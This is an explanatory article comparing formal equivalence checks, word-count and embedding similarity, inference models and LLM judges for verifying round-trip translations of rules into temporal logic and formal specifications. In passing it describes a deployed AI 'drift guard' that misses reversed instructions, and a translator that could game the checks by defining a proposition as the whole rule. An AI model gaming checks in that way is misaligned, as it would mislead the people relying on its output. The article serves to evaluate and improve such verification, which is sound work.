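# Checking round-trip agreement between rules and logic: formal equivalence and text similarity compared

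## What is compared when a rule is translated into logic and back?

Round-trip checking tests whether a translation has kept the meaning of the original by translating it back and seeing whether the two versions agree. For rules, a translator, today usually a large language model, turns a rule written in English into a formula of mathematical logic. It then turns the formula back into English, and often turns that English into a second formula. Anyone checking the translation can then compare the two English texts or the two formulas.

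People translate rules into logic because software can use a formula in ways it can't use a sentence. *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) lists runtime monitoring, testing and the analysis of security and privacy policies among the uses of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of states. Accurate translation is important because a monitor that receives a mistranslated rule will enforce the mistranslation.

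### A consent rule in temporal logic

Take a rule for an AI agent that handles personal data: "Once a user withdraws consent, the agent does not send data unless the user gives consent again." One LTL formula for it is

G(w → (¬s W c))

The lowercase letters are atomic propositions, statements that are either true or false at each step. Here w is true when the user withdraws consent, s when the agent sends data, and c when the user gives consent again. A trace is a sequence of steps, which is endless in standard LTL, and the formula is true or false of a whole trace. The remaining symbols have the following meanings.

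- ¬ means "not". At any step, ¬s is true if the agent sends nothing.
- → means "if ... then". At a step without a withdrawal, the part after the arrow demands nothing.
- W is "weak until". ¬s W c is true at a step if the agent sends nothing from that step until c becomes true. If c never becomes true, the agent has to send nothing for ever.
- G means "always": what follows has to be true now and at every later step. Without G the formula would cover only a withdrawal at the very first step.

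Three other operators are common. U is the ordinary or "strong" until, which works like W but also requires that the awaited event happens at some point. F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". W can be defined using U and G, since a W b is the same as (a U b) or G a.

The difference between W and U is easy to miss in English but clear in traces. In the table, a dash marks a step where none of the three propositions is true, and nothing further happens after step 4.

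| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Formula with W | Same formula with U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | w | – | s | – | false | false |
| B | w | c | s | – | true | true |
| C | w | – | – | – | true | false |
| D | w | c | w | s | false | false |

In trace C the user withdraws consent and never returns, and the agent stays silent. The agent hasn't broken the rule, but the version with U is false there because it requires the user to renew consent. So W is the right choice. In trace D, G makes the prohibition start again when the user withdraws consent a second time.

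The formula also settles two points that the English leaves open. It forbids sending data in the same step as the withdrawal and allows it in the same step as the renewed consent. Another careful translator might decide either point differently.

### Two texts, two formulas

Step 1 translates the original rule, x, into a formula, f. Step 2 translates f back into English, which gives x', and step 3 translates x' into a second formula, f'. A text comparison is between x and x'. A formal comparison checks whether f and f' are logically equivalent, that is, true on exactly the same traces. An algorithm can decide this.

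The two comparisons therefore cover different stretches of the trip, as two invented cases with the consent rule show.

Suppose step 1 produces the correct formula above, and step 2 renders it as "After a user withdraws consent, the agent must not send data until the user consents again." Step 3 then translates "until" in its strong sense and produces G(w → (¬s U c)). Most readers would accept x' as a restatement of x. The formulas are not equivalent, and trace C is a counterexample, meaning that one formula is true on it and the other is false. The error is in step 3, and f is correct.

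Now suppose step 1 loses the G, so the formula f is w → (¬s W c). Step 2 faithfully describes f as a rule about a withdrawal "at the start", and step 3 returns the same formula. The formal comparison passes, although f is wrong. Only a comparison of x with x' can reveal the error, through the words "at the start" in x'.

So a text comparison tests steps 1 and 2 together, and a formal comparison tests steps 2 and 3 together. The formal comparison leaves out step 1, the step that matters to anyone using f, because it does not take x as an input. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) calls formal agreement "necessary but not sufficient" for a faithful result. Formal agreement is clearly not sufficient. It is necessary for the whole trip to be faithful but not for f alone, since the "until" case shows that f can be faithful while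 f' is not.

Some systems stop at x' without making a second formula. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) translates statements about Java programs into executable conditions. A language model then describes each condition in English, and a model scores how well the clauses of the description match those of the original, in both directions. One statement concerns inserting an element into a list at a "valid" index. The description of one candidate condition required an index "less than the list size", which excludes insertion at the end. It scored 0.525 out of 1, below the cut-off of 0.6, so the system dropped the condition. Amrollahi and colleagues compare both the texts and the formulas, for rules from two Texas statutes, but use only the formal comparison to guide repairs.

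### Why do without a reference formula?

A new rule has no reference formula, meaning one that people have already accepted as the correct translation, so f cannot be graded by comparing it with one. If such a formula existed, f would not be needed.

Writing a formula is also harder than checking a finished one against its source. Danso and colleagues cite earlier work in which even experts struggled to express English requirements in LTL. But checking by hand gets harder as the vocabulary grows, and Amrollahi and colleagues consider it impractical for their statutory vocabulary of close to 200 predicates. Simpler checks do not test meaning. A parser would accept the faulty version of the consent rule with U because it is well formed.

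Benchmark builders have another reason to use round-trip checks. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) points out that fixed, hand-labelled test sets are expensive to produce and may end up in the training data of later models, whose high scores could then reflect memorization.

### Where the idea came from

Machine translation faced the same shortage of references much earlier, and round trips have a mixed record there. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) traces the practice to a 1970 paper by Brislin. Round trips are attractive because judging an English-to-German translation directly requires a German reference or a judge who reads German, while a round trip only requires comparing two English sentences.

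By the mid-2000s, researchers were advising against round-trip evaluation because its scores correlated poorly with the same systems' scores against reference translations. Two later papers attribute the poor correlation to different causes.

In *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, Moon, Cho and Park (2020) blame the older studies' results on their use of BLEU, which counts shared word sequences and so penalizes paraphrase. In one of their examples, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back from German as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately", and a sentence-level version of BLEU ranked it 1,947th of 1,997. Moon and colleagues replaced BLEU with similarity measures built on neural language models. For 22 English–German systems, one such measure's correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.91 to 0.95, depending on which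 of eight systems translated the text back, while BLEU's ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. But from English into Chinese, the same neural measure's correlation was only 0.26.

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, attribute the poor agreement between round-trip and one-way scores to copying. The statistical translation systems of that time left unknown words untranslated. An English word left in a German sentence is an error, but it returns unchanged in the translation back to English and is scored as correct. When Zhuo and colleagues stopped such systems from copying, the rank correlation between the two scores rose from −0.40 to 0.60 for English to German, but only from −0.11 to 0.20 for German to English.

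Translation researchers have since returned to the method. Skorobogat and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and user ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare model outputs, though across only six model variants. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that translates 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, uses the round trip because language models judge English far more reliably than low-resource languages. It also acknowledges that the result mixes the quality of the outward translation with that of the return, a standing limitation of the method. As in the "until" case, a fault on the way back counts against a sound f.

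The other precedent comes from programming. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) borrows from software testing, where testers check that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original data. A model describes a piece of code in English, then writes new code from its own description, and the program's existing unit tests check whether the new code does the same job. The score is the average pass rate over several sampled descriptions. Across seven models, it correlated at 0.96 with the usual score on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with human-written descriptions.

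Running unit tests was a step towards formal comparison, since it gives evidence about behaviour that a similarity score for two texts does not. Unit tests still try only a limited number of inputs, and Allamanis and colleagues call them a proxy because proving two programs equivalent is hard in practice. For LTL formulas, equivalence can be determined exactly.

They also noticed that the second model can sometimes succeed without a description, because the surrounding code reveals the answer. So they ran the return step again with an empty instruction and subtracted that score from the original. On HumanEval, the descriptions from the weakest of the seven models scored slightly lower than the empty instruction.

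### Three designs that are easy to confuse

Studies of rules and formulas use the equivalence check in three different arrangements, and a pass means something different in each.

A *rule-first round trip* starts from a sentence that a person wrote and that has no reference formula. Amrollahi and colleagues use this design, which has all four items, x, f, x' and f', to decide whether to trust a particular f. A pass is evidence for f, and its strength depends on how often the check misses errors like the lost G.

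A *formula-first round trip* starts from f. In the version by Karia and colleagues, a program generates a formula from a grammar, a language model translates it into English, and the same model, with its context cleared, translates the English back into a formula. A theorem prover or solver then compares the two formulas. One of their examples starts with "p1 and p2 and p1", where p1 stands for "it is raining today" and p2 for "it was sunny yesterday". The model's English mentions each fact once, and the model translates it back as "p1 and p2", which correctly passes the check because the two formulas are equivalent. The starting formula is the reference, so there is no step 1 that could introduce an error. There is also only one English text, so a text comparison has no second text to use.

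A pass can still mislead if the intermediate English is wrong and the translation back into logic undoes the error. Karia and colleagues put the probability of this at (1 − p_I)(1 − p_A)p_H, where p_I is the chance that the model describes the formula correctly, p_A is the chance that it translates the description correctly, and p_H is the chance that it produces an equivalent of the original formula from a wrong description. With illustrative values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the probability is one in a thousand. They expect p_H to shrink as models improve, but it need not be small when one model does both translations. A model that always writes "until" for W and always reads "until" as W will return the starting formula, even if an English reader would understand the sentence differently. The score measures the model's performance and does not establish that a formula is correct for any rule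 somebody wrote.

A *reference benchmark* tests the translation into logic without a round trip. Danso and colleagues give a model an English sentence, then use the model checker NuSMV to test whether the model's formula f and a reference formula imply each other. Their main set has 306 sentences with reference formulas, and a second set has 141 from textbooks. If the reference is right, a failed test means that step 1 failed, which neither kind of round trip can establish by itself. The method works only for sentences that somebody has already translated.

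In all three designs, the two formulas have to use the same atomic propositions. Danso and colleagues point out that if one formula uses s for "the agent sends data" and the other uses t for "a transfer takes place", the question of whether they are equivalent has no useful answer. All three studies therefore put a fixed vocabulary into the prompt.

A fixed vocabulary also prevents the logical counterpart of copying. A translator free to invent its own propositions could let r stand for "the agent follows the consent rule", define r by quoting the rule in full, and give G r as the formula. This would pass any round-trip check, in both English and logic, but a monitor could not use it. When Danso and colleagues let models choose the propositions, several did a mild form of this by treating "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" as one indivisible statement, with the "not"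 and the "and" inside it.

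## What do text-similarity scores measure?

A text comparison scores the similarity of the original rule, x, and the back-translation, x', and a system then compares the score with a cut-off. The oldest method counts shared words. Newer methods compare vectors from a neural network, or use a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A large language model can also judge the pair directly. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tests language-model judges and several round-trip checks, including formal equivalence, on the same translations.

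### Counting shared words

The program counts how often each word occurs in each sentence, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers, or vector. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cosine = (sum of the products of matching counts) ÷ (length of vector 1 × length of vector 2)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared counts. Two sentences score 0 if they have no words in common and 1 if they have the same words in the same proportions.

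The consent rule was "Once a user withdraws consent, the agent does not send data unless the user gives consent again." Three of its words ("user", "consent" and "the") occur twice and eleven occur once, so the squared length of its word-count vector is 3 × 4 + 11 × 1 = 23. Deleting "not" lowers the squared length to 22. Multiplying each word's counts in the two versions and adding the products also gives 22, so the cosine is 22 ÷ √(23 × 22), or about 0.98. The table compares this with four other changes.

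| Second sentence | Same rule? | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "withdraws" and "gives" change places | No | 23 ÷ 23 | 1.00 |
| "not" deleted ("the agent does send data") | No | 22 ÷ √(23 × 22) | 0.98 |
| "until" in place of "unless" | Not if "until" is strong | 22 ÷ 23 | 0.96 |
| "After a user withdraws consent, the agent must not send data until the user consents again" | Yes, to most readers | 17 ÷ √(23 × 20) | 0.79 |
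| "It never happens that consent is withdrawn and data is then sent while no new consent has been given" | Yes | 5 ÷ 23 | 0.22 |

The order is almost the reverse of what a checker needs. The top sentence forbids the agent from sending data once the user has consented and allows it after a withdrawal, but it gets a perfect score because it contains exactly the same words as the original. The bottom sentence keeps the meaning but shares only "consent" and "data" with the original, since "withdrawn" doesn't match "withdraws" and "sent" doesn't match "send". Reducing every word to its dictionary form raises its score only to 0.32.

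A word count also ignores which clause a condition belongs to. "The agent deletes the data and, if the user asks, sends a report" scores 1 against "If the user asks, the agent deletes the data and sends a report", although the deletion is unconditional only in the first sentence. A word count ignores the scope of a negation too, so "The agent may send data and not keep a copy" scores 1 against "The agent may not send data and keep a copy".

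A common refinement is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which multiplies each word's count by a weight that is higher for rarer words. The weight is often ln(N ÷ n), where N is the number of texts in a collection and n is the number that contain the word. Among 1,000 rules, a word found in 500 has a weight of 0.69 and a word found in 10 has a weight of 4.61. The same two sentences can therefore score differently when the collection changes.

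The weighting helps a program match documents by subject, because a document's subject shows mostly in its rare words. It does little to detect changes in logic, because "not", "if" and "or" are common words. Suppose "not" weighs 0.69 and every other word in the consent rule weighs 2. Deleting "not" then gives a cosine of 0.997, which is closer to 1 than without the weighting. Some programs discard very common words before counting, and if "not" is on their list, the two sentences score exactly 1.

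### A TF-IDF cut-off on 2,100 translations

*VeriTrans* (Liu and Srivastva, 2026) uses a TF-IDF score to decide which translations to keep. It works with propositional logic, which has "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" but no operators for time. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translates an English specification into a formula and then describes the formula in English. The system rejects the translation if the TF-IDF cosine between the two English texts is below 75%.

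The test set, SatBench, has 2,100 specifications with reference formulas. The median score was 87.73 and the mean was 80.20. Of the specifications, 1,422 (67.7%) reached the cut-off. Liu and Srivastva also report how often the formula was equivalent to the reference in each score band. Multiplying those rates by the number of specifications in each band gives the approximate counts in the last two columns.

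| Score | Specifications | Equivalence rate | Equivalent formulas | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 800 | 98.3% | 786 | 14 |
| 80 to 90 | 471 | 95.6% | 450 | 21 |
| 70 to 80 | 277 | 85.2% | 236 | 41 |
| Below 70 | 552 | 54.1% | 299 | 253 |

The score carries information about correctness, but more than half of the formulas scoring below 70 were right, and about 14 of the 800 highest-scoring formulas were wrong. A cut-off at 70 would accept about 83% of the equivalent formulas (its accept recall) and reject about 77% of the wrong ones (its reject specificity). Raising it to 90 would reject 96% of the wrong formulas but accept only 44% of the equivalent ones.

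These results are much better than the consent example would suggest. One likely reason is that the prompt for translating back into English describes each variable. A faithful back-translation can then repeat much of the original wording, and one that omits a condition will be missing several words. A system whose back-translations read like the "It never happens that ..." sentence would not have this advantage.

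The cut-off made little difference when success was measured by labels instead of equivalence. The label is either satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole specification true, or unsatisfiable. VeriTrans gave the correct label for 94.46% of all specifications and for 94.2% of those that passed the cut-off at 75. Accuracy stayed near 94% as Liu and Srivastva moved the cut-off from 60 to 95. If the two percentages come from the same run, VeriTrans labelled about 95% of the 678 rejected specifications correctly, a slightly higher share than for the accepted ones.

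A correct satisfiability label is much weaker evidence of a correct translation than logical equivalence is. "The agent sends data" and "the agent does not send data" are both satisfiable, so a translator could confuse them and still get the label right. The system's labels were correct for 99.81% of satisfiable specifications and 89.13% of unsatisfiable ones.

The equivalence rates also need caution. Under the standard definition, all unsatisfiable formulas are equivalent because none is ever true. The two accuracy figures imply that about half of the specifications are unsatisfiable. A translation of one of these could garble several conditions and still count as equivalent, as long as the result was also unsatisfiable.

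Liu and Srivastva write that their procedure "does not test semantic equivalence" between the text and the formula, and that a low score does not show that a formula is wrong. They accept losing some correct translations to get fewer wrong ones.

They also fine-tuned the model in both directions on examples from SatBench. With 150 examples, the mean similarity score on a subset of 201 specifications rose from 80.2 to 87.7, and label accuracy from 91.8% to 94.5%. Some of the gain in similarity may come from style, since the model that writes the back-translations was trained on SatBench's sentences.

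### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model is a neural network that converts a text into a vector with a fixed number of entries. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), training places the vectors of texts with similar meanings close together, so the cosine between two vectors can be used to measure similarity in meaning. The cosine formula is the same as for word counts, but the entries no longer correspond to individual words. "Sent" can therefore be close to "send", and word order can affect the cosine.

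In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) made early use of embeddings on back-translated mathematics. A language model wrote several candidate formalizations of each problem. An automated prover grouped the logically equivalent candidates, and each candidate received a score based on the size of its group. The language model also translated each candidate back into English, and a second score measured the similarity between that English and the original, using embeddings from BERT, an earlier neural language model. They ranked the candidates by a weighted combination of the two scores.

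One problem in Li and colleagues' tests is to find the product of 0.666... and 6, which is 4. A correct formalization is "if x = 2/3 and y = 6, then xy = 4". This is logically equivalent to "4 = 4", since both are always true, so the prover can't distinguish the correct formalization from a useless one. But the back-translation of "4 = 4" looks nothing like the original problem. With GPT-4, the combined ranking improved on the baselines by up to 7.8% and 10.7% on the two sets of problems tested.

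Ranking candidates is easier than accepting or rejecting a single formula, because the right candidate only has to score higher than its rivals. Accepting or rejecting one formula requires a cut-off, so the score itself has to indicate whether the meaning matches. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) reports cosine similarities of about 0.62 to 0.78 between mathematical statements and their paraphrases, and takes these scores as a sign that the meaning survived. A cut-off of 0.8 would reject such paraphrases.

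Sentences with opposite meanings often get high similarity scores. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human annotators rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as nearly identical in meaning to it. Nine embedding models gave this paraphrase cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.95 with the original, and gave a negated version of the original 0.93 to 0.97. The negated version scored higher than the paraphrase with eight models and tied with the ninth.

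Cao then ran a larger comparison on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1, the models scored a sentence as more similar to its own negation than to its partner in 52% of cases. Even for pairs rated above 0.8, this happened in about 23% of cases. Cao concludes that the models prioritize topic and syntax over negation.

Small edits are harder to detect from similarity scores when sentences are long. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests a sentence of about 40 words about funding for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. Legal rules are often at least as long as this sentence.

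#### Negation is not the hardest case

Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, made controlled changes to English sentences and tested whether embedding models placed a foreign-language translation closer to the original or to the altered version. Of the four types of change, the models detected plain negation most easily. They did worse when the change swapped who did what to whom, replaced a word with its opposite, or replaced it with a broader term, such as "bird" for "penguin". All three can occur in a mistranslated rule. Accuracy also fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs, although the change affected only one sentence in each paragraph.

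Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a check that is close to a round-trip text comparison. A "drift guard" in a deployed AI system embedded an instruction and its rewrite, and raised an alarm if their cosine similarity was below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms because all of them scored at least 0.83. "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" scored 0.9608 against a version that began "Administer the study drug".

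Changing the cut-off would not have solved the problem. Frias measured how well the score separated faithful from unfaithful rewrites with AUROC, which here is the chance that a random faithful rewrite scores higher than a random unfaithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On two sets of rewrites, the AUROC was 0.433 and 0.442 for negation, 0.160 and 0.067 for changes to quantities, and 0.000 and 0.125 for "must" weakened to "should". The 0.000 means that every weakened instruction in the first set scored as more similar to its original than any faithful rewrite did.

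Frias attributes this to the fact that reversing an instruction usually takes one or two words, while restating it faithfully can change nearly all of them. To separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, he built pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original. The two best embedding models then reached AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. This suggests that similarity scores from good embeddings reflect reversals, but ordinary differences in wording can affect the scores more. Replacing the guard's model with one of these two did not fix the guard's performance on natural rewrites. The study is small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording, one annotator and one deployed system.

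If a system's back-translations always stayed close to the original wording, the comparison would be more like Frias's matched pairs, where the better models had some success. Free paraphrase would make it more like the conditions in which the guard failed.

Text-similarity scores are also weak at distinguishing numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, for example 20% and 5%. The models had to place the right answer closer to the question than the wrong one. Their average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy reached 62% for decimals such as 0.5 and fell to chance for four-digit integers. This task is harder than noticing that "30 days" has become "90 days", because it requires some reasoning about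 size. However, the quantity changes in Frias's audit were of the simpler kind, and the guard missed them all.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found a similar pattern for facts in general. They took 1,000 correct answers and changed only the key fact in each, for example by replacing "Paris" with "Madrid". The cosine similarity between each correct answer and its altered version averaged 0.91.

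### Inference in both directions

Natural language inference (NLI) tests for a more logical relation, entailment. An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A round-trip check runs the model in both directions, because two texts with the same meaning should entail each other. The back-translation x' has added nothing if x entails x', and has lost nothing if x' entails x.

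Amrollahi and colleagues apply this to their statutes with BART-large, a model of about 0.4 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned on a general collection of inference examples. A pair counts as "Equivalent" if the lower of its two entailment probabilities is at least 0.7 and the higher of its two contradiction probabilities is below 0.2. It counts as a "Contradiction" if the higher contradiction probability is at least 0.6. The remaining pairs fall into four categories, including "Strengthened" and "Weakened".

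These categories show the direction of entailment, which a cosine can't do because it is the same in both directions. If the back-translation of the consent rule required the user to renew consent at some point, it would entail the original but not follow from it, so the correct label would be "Strengthened". If it covered only a withdrawal at the very start, it would follow from the original but not entail it, and the correct label would be "Weakened". A perfect NLI model would make both distinctions.

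Real NLI models are also sensitive to wording. Amrollahi and colleagues found that back-translations tended to repeat predicate names from the formal vocabulary, which made them wordier than the statutes. As a result, the model often classified a faithful back-translation as "Strengthened". They therefore count only "Contradiction" and "Unrelated" as signs that the meaning has drifted. They also warn that the model has a known bias towards texts that share many words.

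Hoche and colleagues measured the effect of length on pairs of correct answers such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", and found an average NLI similarity of only 0.29. They attribute the low score to the models' training, which teaches one-way entailment and leaves the models sensitive to differences in wording and length. A terse statute and a literal description of its formula can differ similarly in length.

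NLI models can learn to handle negation. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that RoBERTa-large reached 100% accuracy on all six parts of ScoNe-NLI after training on other sentences from the same collection. The test sentences contain up to two negations, which may or may not apply to the part that determines the answer. *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation* (2025) reports a smaller gain for a smaller model. Extra training examples raised that model's accuracy from 78.9% to 91.3% on contradictions that involve negation, and from 80.5% to 86.7% on entailments.

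It is less certain whether such training carries over to new material. When Frias tried an NLI model in place of the drift guard's cosine, it had an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set of rewrites but 0.533 on the set from a separate authoring session. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure was 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could have been guessing or could have had a modest ability to tell the rewrites apart.

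*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) notes that a negated rewrite can preserve the meaning of a whole summary and still look contradictory when an NLI model checks it sentence by sentence. Back-translations of formulas can have the same problem when a rule becomes several sentences, because an obligation and its exception may each seem to contradict the original unless the model checks them together.

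## How well do language models judge whether two statements of a rule agree?

A large language model can read a rule and its exceptions together, and it can be prompted to compare meaning and ignore wording. This should help with pairs that similarity scores and sentence-by-sentence inference get wrong. Researchers have set up language models as judges in three ways.

- A *direct judge* receives the original rule, x, and the formula, f, and decides whether they agree. Nobody translates f back into English.
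- In a *blind round trip*, one model describes f in English without access to x. A second model then compares that description, x', with x.
- *Clause coverage* also compares x with x', but the judge looks for a counterpart in x' to every clause of x, and for a counterpart in x to every clause of x'.

A model can also compare two formulas, as in some work on strategic logic. *FOL-Proof* runs direct judges and a clause-coverage check alongside formal checks.

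### How the rule can influence the reading of the formula

Suppose a translator produces the faulty version of the consent rule, G(w → (¬s U c)), which requires the user to give consent again at some point. A direct judge compares this formula with the original rule, which has no such requirement. Because the formula has the expected propositions in the expected order, the judge can easily misread U as the rule's "unless". A model that receives only the formula hasn't seen the rule, so it doesn't expect U to mean "unless". If it describes U correctly, x' will include the extra requirement in plain English, where the judge can find it.

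In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) withhold the original requirement from the model that describes the formal specification. In one of their examples, the requirement is to sort a list, but the specification demands only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A model that has just read "sort a list" may describe the specification as sorting and miss that the output need not contain the items from the input. Prompting the model to disregard the requirement might not prevent this.

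In one cited study, a model judge's grade for an answer shifted towards a previous score shown next to it, even though that score carried no information.

### Testing judges with harmless edits

Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement, and labelled each pair as agreeing or disagreeing. Of these, 362 come from the textbook programs of *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier round-trip study. Their formal statements are contracts, which state what a program requires of its input and guarantees about its output. The contracts are written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The other 2,872 pairs are mathematics competition problems with theorem statements in the proof languages Lean 4 (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656).

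To get pairs that disagree, benchmark builders usually introduce an error into one side of a correct pair. Amster and colleagues did this by, for example, negating a theorem or replacing "for all" with "there exists". If only the disagreeing pairs were edited, a judge could score well just by detecting edits. They therefore also made 1,029 edits that preserve the meaning, such as adding a double negation or "and true", and labelled the resulting pairs as agreeing. These pairs make up almost a third of the whole set and more than half of the 1,854 agreeing pairs. For Dafny and Lean, a program proved each edited statement equivalent to its original, while the edits for Isabelle and Rocq follow rules that preserve the meaning of any statement.

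One Dafny requirement is "Swap two integers." The harmless edit joins the contract's two guarantees with "and". One damaged version guarantees that both integers stay unchanged, and another allows only inputs where the first integer is 0. A third keeps the contract but changes the requirement to "Assign the second integer to the first integer."

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the descriptions, and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. Sonnet was also the direct judge, which answered only yes or no. The round-trip prompts list common kinds of mismatch and rewrites that leave the meaning unchanged, so Amster and colleagues tested a second direct judge with the same list. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which Amster and colleagues call macro recall. It is the average of the percentage of matching pairs the judge accepts and the percentage of mismatched pairs it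 rejects, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50.

| Check | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Round trip, judge also receives the formal statement | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Blind round trip | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The blind round trip beat the plain direct judge by 8.2 to 9.8 points, but the list alone accounts for 3.4 to 4.9 of those points. The remaining 4.2 to 6.0 points more fairly measure what the round trip adds. This remaining lead is unlikely to be due to chance, because in every language the round trip corrected significantly more of the informed direct judge's errors than it introduced. On Dafny, the smallest set, it corrected 24 errors and introduced 9.

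Most of the round trip's gain came from accepting more correct statements. The informed direct judge accepted between 66.5% and 85.6% of them, depending on the language, and the blind round trip accepted between 77.8% and 91.7%. The round trip was better at rejecting wrong statements only on Dafny, where it rejected 94.5% of them and the direct judge rejected 92.3%. On Lean, the direct judge rejected 95.9% and the round trip 88.4%, so the round trip let through nearly three times as many wrong statements. Someone who mainly wants to keep wrong formulas out of a monitor might prefer the direct judge on Lean, despite its lower balanced accuracy.

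With the list, the direct judge rejected correct statements more often than it accepted wrong ones, which suggests that a bias towards agreement is not its main problem. One likely reason for the rejections is that a judge can treat unfamiliar notation as an error, and a plain English description removes the notation.

#### What happened when the describing model received the rule

The clearest evidence of bias comes from a version in which the model that wrote the description also received the requirement. The share of mismatches that the judge detected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. Accept recall stayed the same or rose, so balanced accuracy fell by only 0.8 to 3.0 points. These results are consistent with the descriptions repeating the requirement, which would make both correct and incorrect formal statements look faithful.

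Amster and colleagues changed three other parts of the procedure.

- They removed the back-translation and kept the judge's prompt. Balanced accuracy fell by 2.8 to 6.0 points compared with the version whose judge receives both the description and the formal statement. It ended below the informed direct judge in every language.
- They gave the judge the formal statement in addition to the description. This cost 1.4 to 4.5 points, because the judge rejected more correct statements. Accept recall fell by 9.9 to 12.0 points in the three proof languages and by 2.8 on Dafny.
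- They deleted from the lists some of the harmless rewrites that occur in the test. Scores changed by at most 0.8 points, so the lists were not simply an answer key.

The describing model can sometimes see hints about the original requirement. In one Dafny pair, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array, but the contract removes the last. The contract contains the function name "remove_front", which hints at the requirement. The model still correctly described a result with "all elements except the last one", and the judge rejected the pair. In their own experiments, Sun and colleagues replaced descriptive function names with neutral ones because a name alone could reveal a lot. The propositions in a rule's formula can give similar hints if they have names like "consent_withdrawn".

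#### The gain nearly disappears with a strong judge

Amster and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other judges, on the version of the round trip where the judge also receives the formal statement. The table gives the lowest and highest balanced accuracy across the four languages.

| Judge | Direct | Direct with the list | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.7–75.1 | 54.3–80.3 | 77.9–83.8 |
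| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.7–69.0 | 69.7–84.0 | 82.0–87.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4–94.8 | 92.2–95.6 | 92.8–96.1 |

DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off, which may partly explain its low scores as a direct judge. With Gemini, the strongest judge, the round trip scored within one point of the informed direct judge in every language, and slightly below it in two. Gemini as a plain direct judge also beat Sonnet's blind round trip by 3.4 to 6.7 points in the three proof languages, so a better judge helped more there than a second step. The blind round trip might help Gemini a little, since it was the better version for Sonnet, but the comparison did not include that combination.

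Gemini's scores also left little room for improvement, and the test may be too easy to separate good judges. Plain negation accounts for 92% of the wrong statements in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and Amster and colleagues call it the easiest defect in the set to catch. Every item is a single contract or theorem short enough to read in one go, and none is a legal rule or a statement in temporal logic.

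### Why did the round trip lose in *Mathesis*?

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, had earlier compared a direct judge with a round trip on mathematical problems, and the direct judge performed better. They reported precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1. They also tested their own method, LeanScorer.

| Check | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
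| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

The meaning of recall is not entirely clear here. Yu and colleagues describe the round trip's low recall as a failure to find inconsistencies, but elsewhere they use "false positives" for wrong statements that pass the check, which implies that recall is the share of correct statements accepted. On the second reading, for every 100 correct statements in the test, the direct judge accepted all 100 and about 37 wrong ones, while the round trip accepted 50 of the correct statements and about 4 wrong ones.

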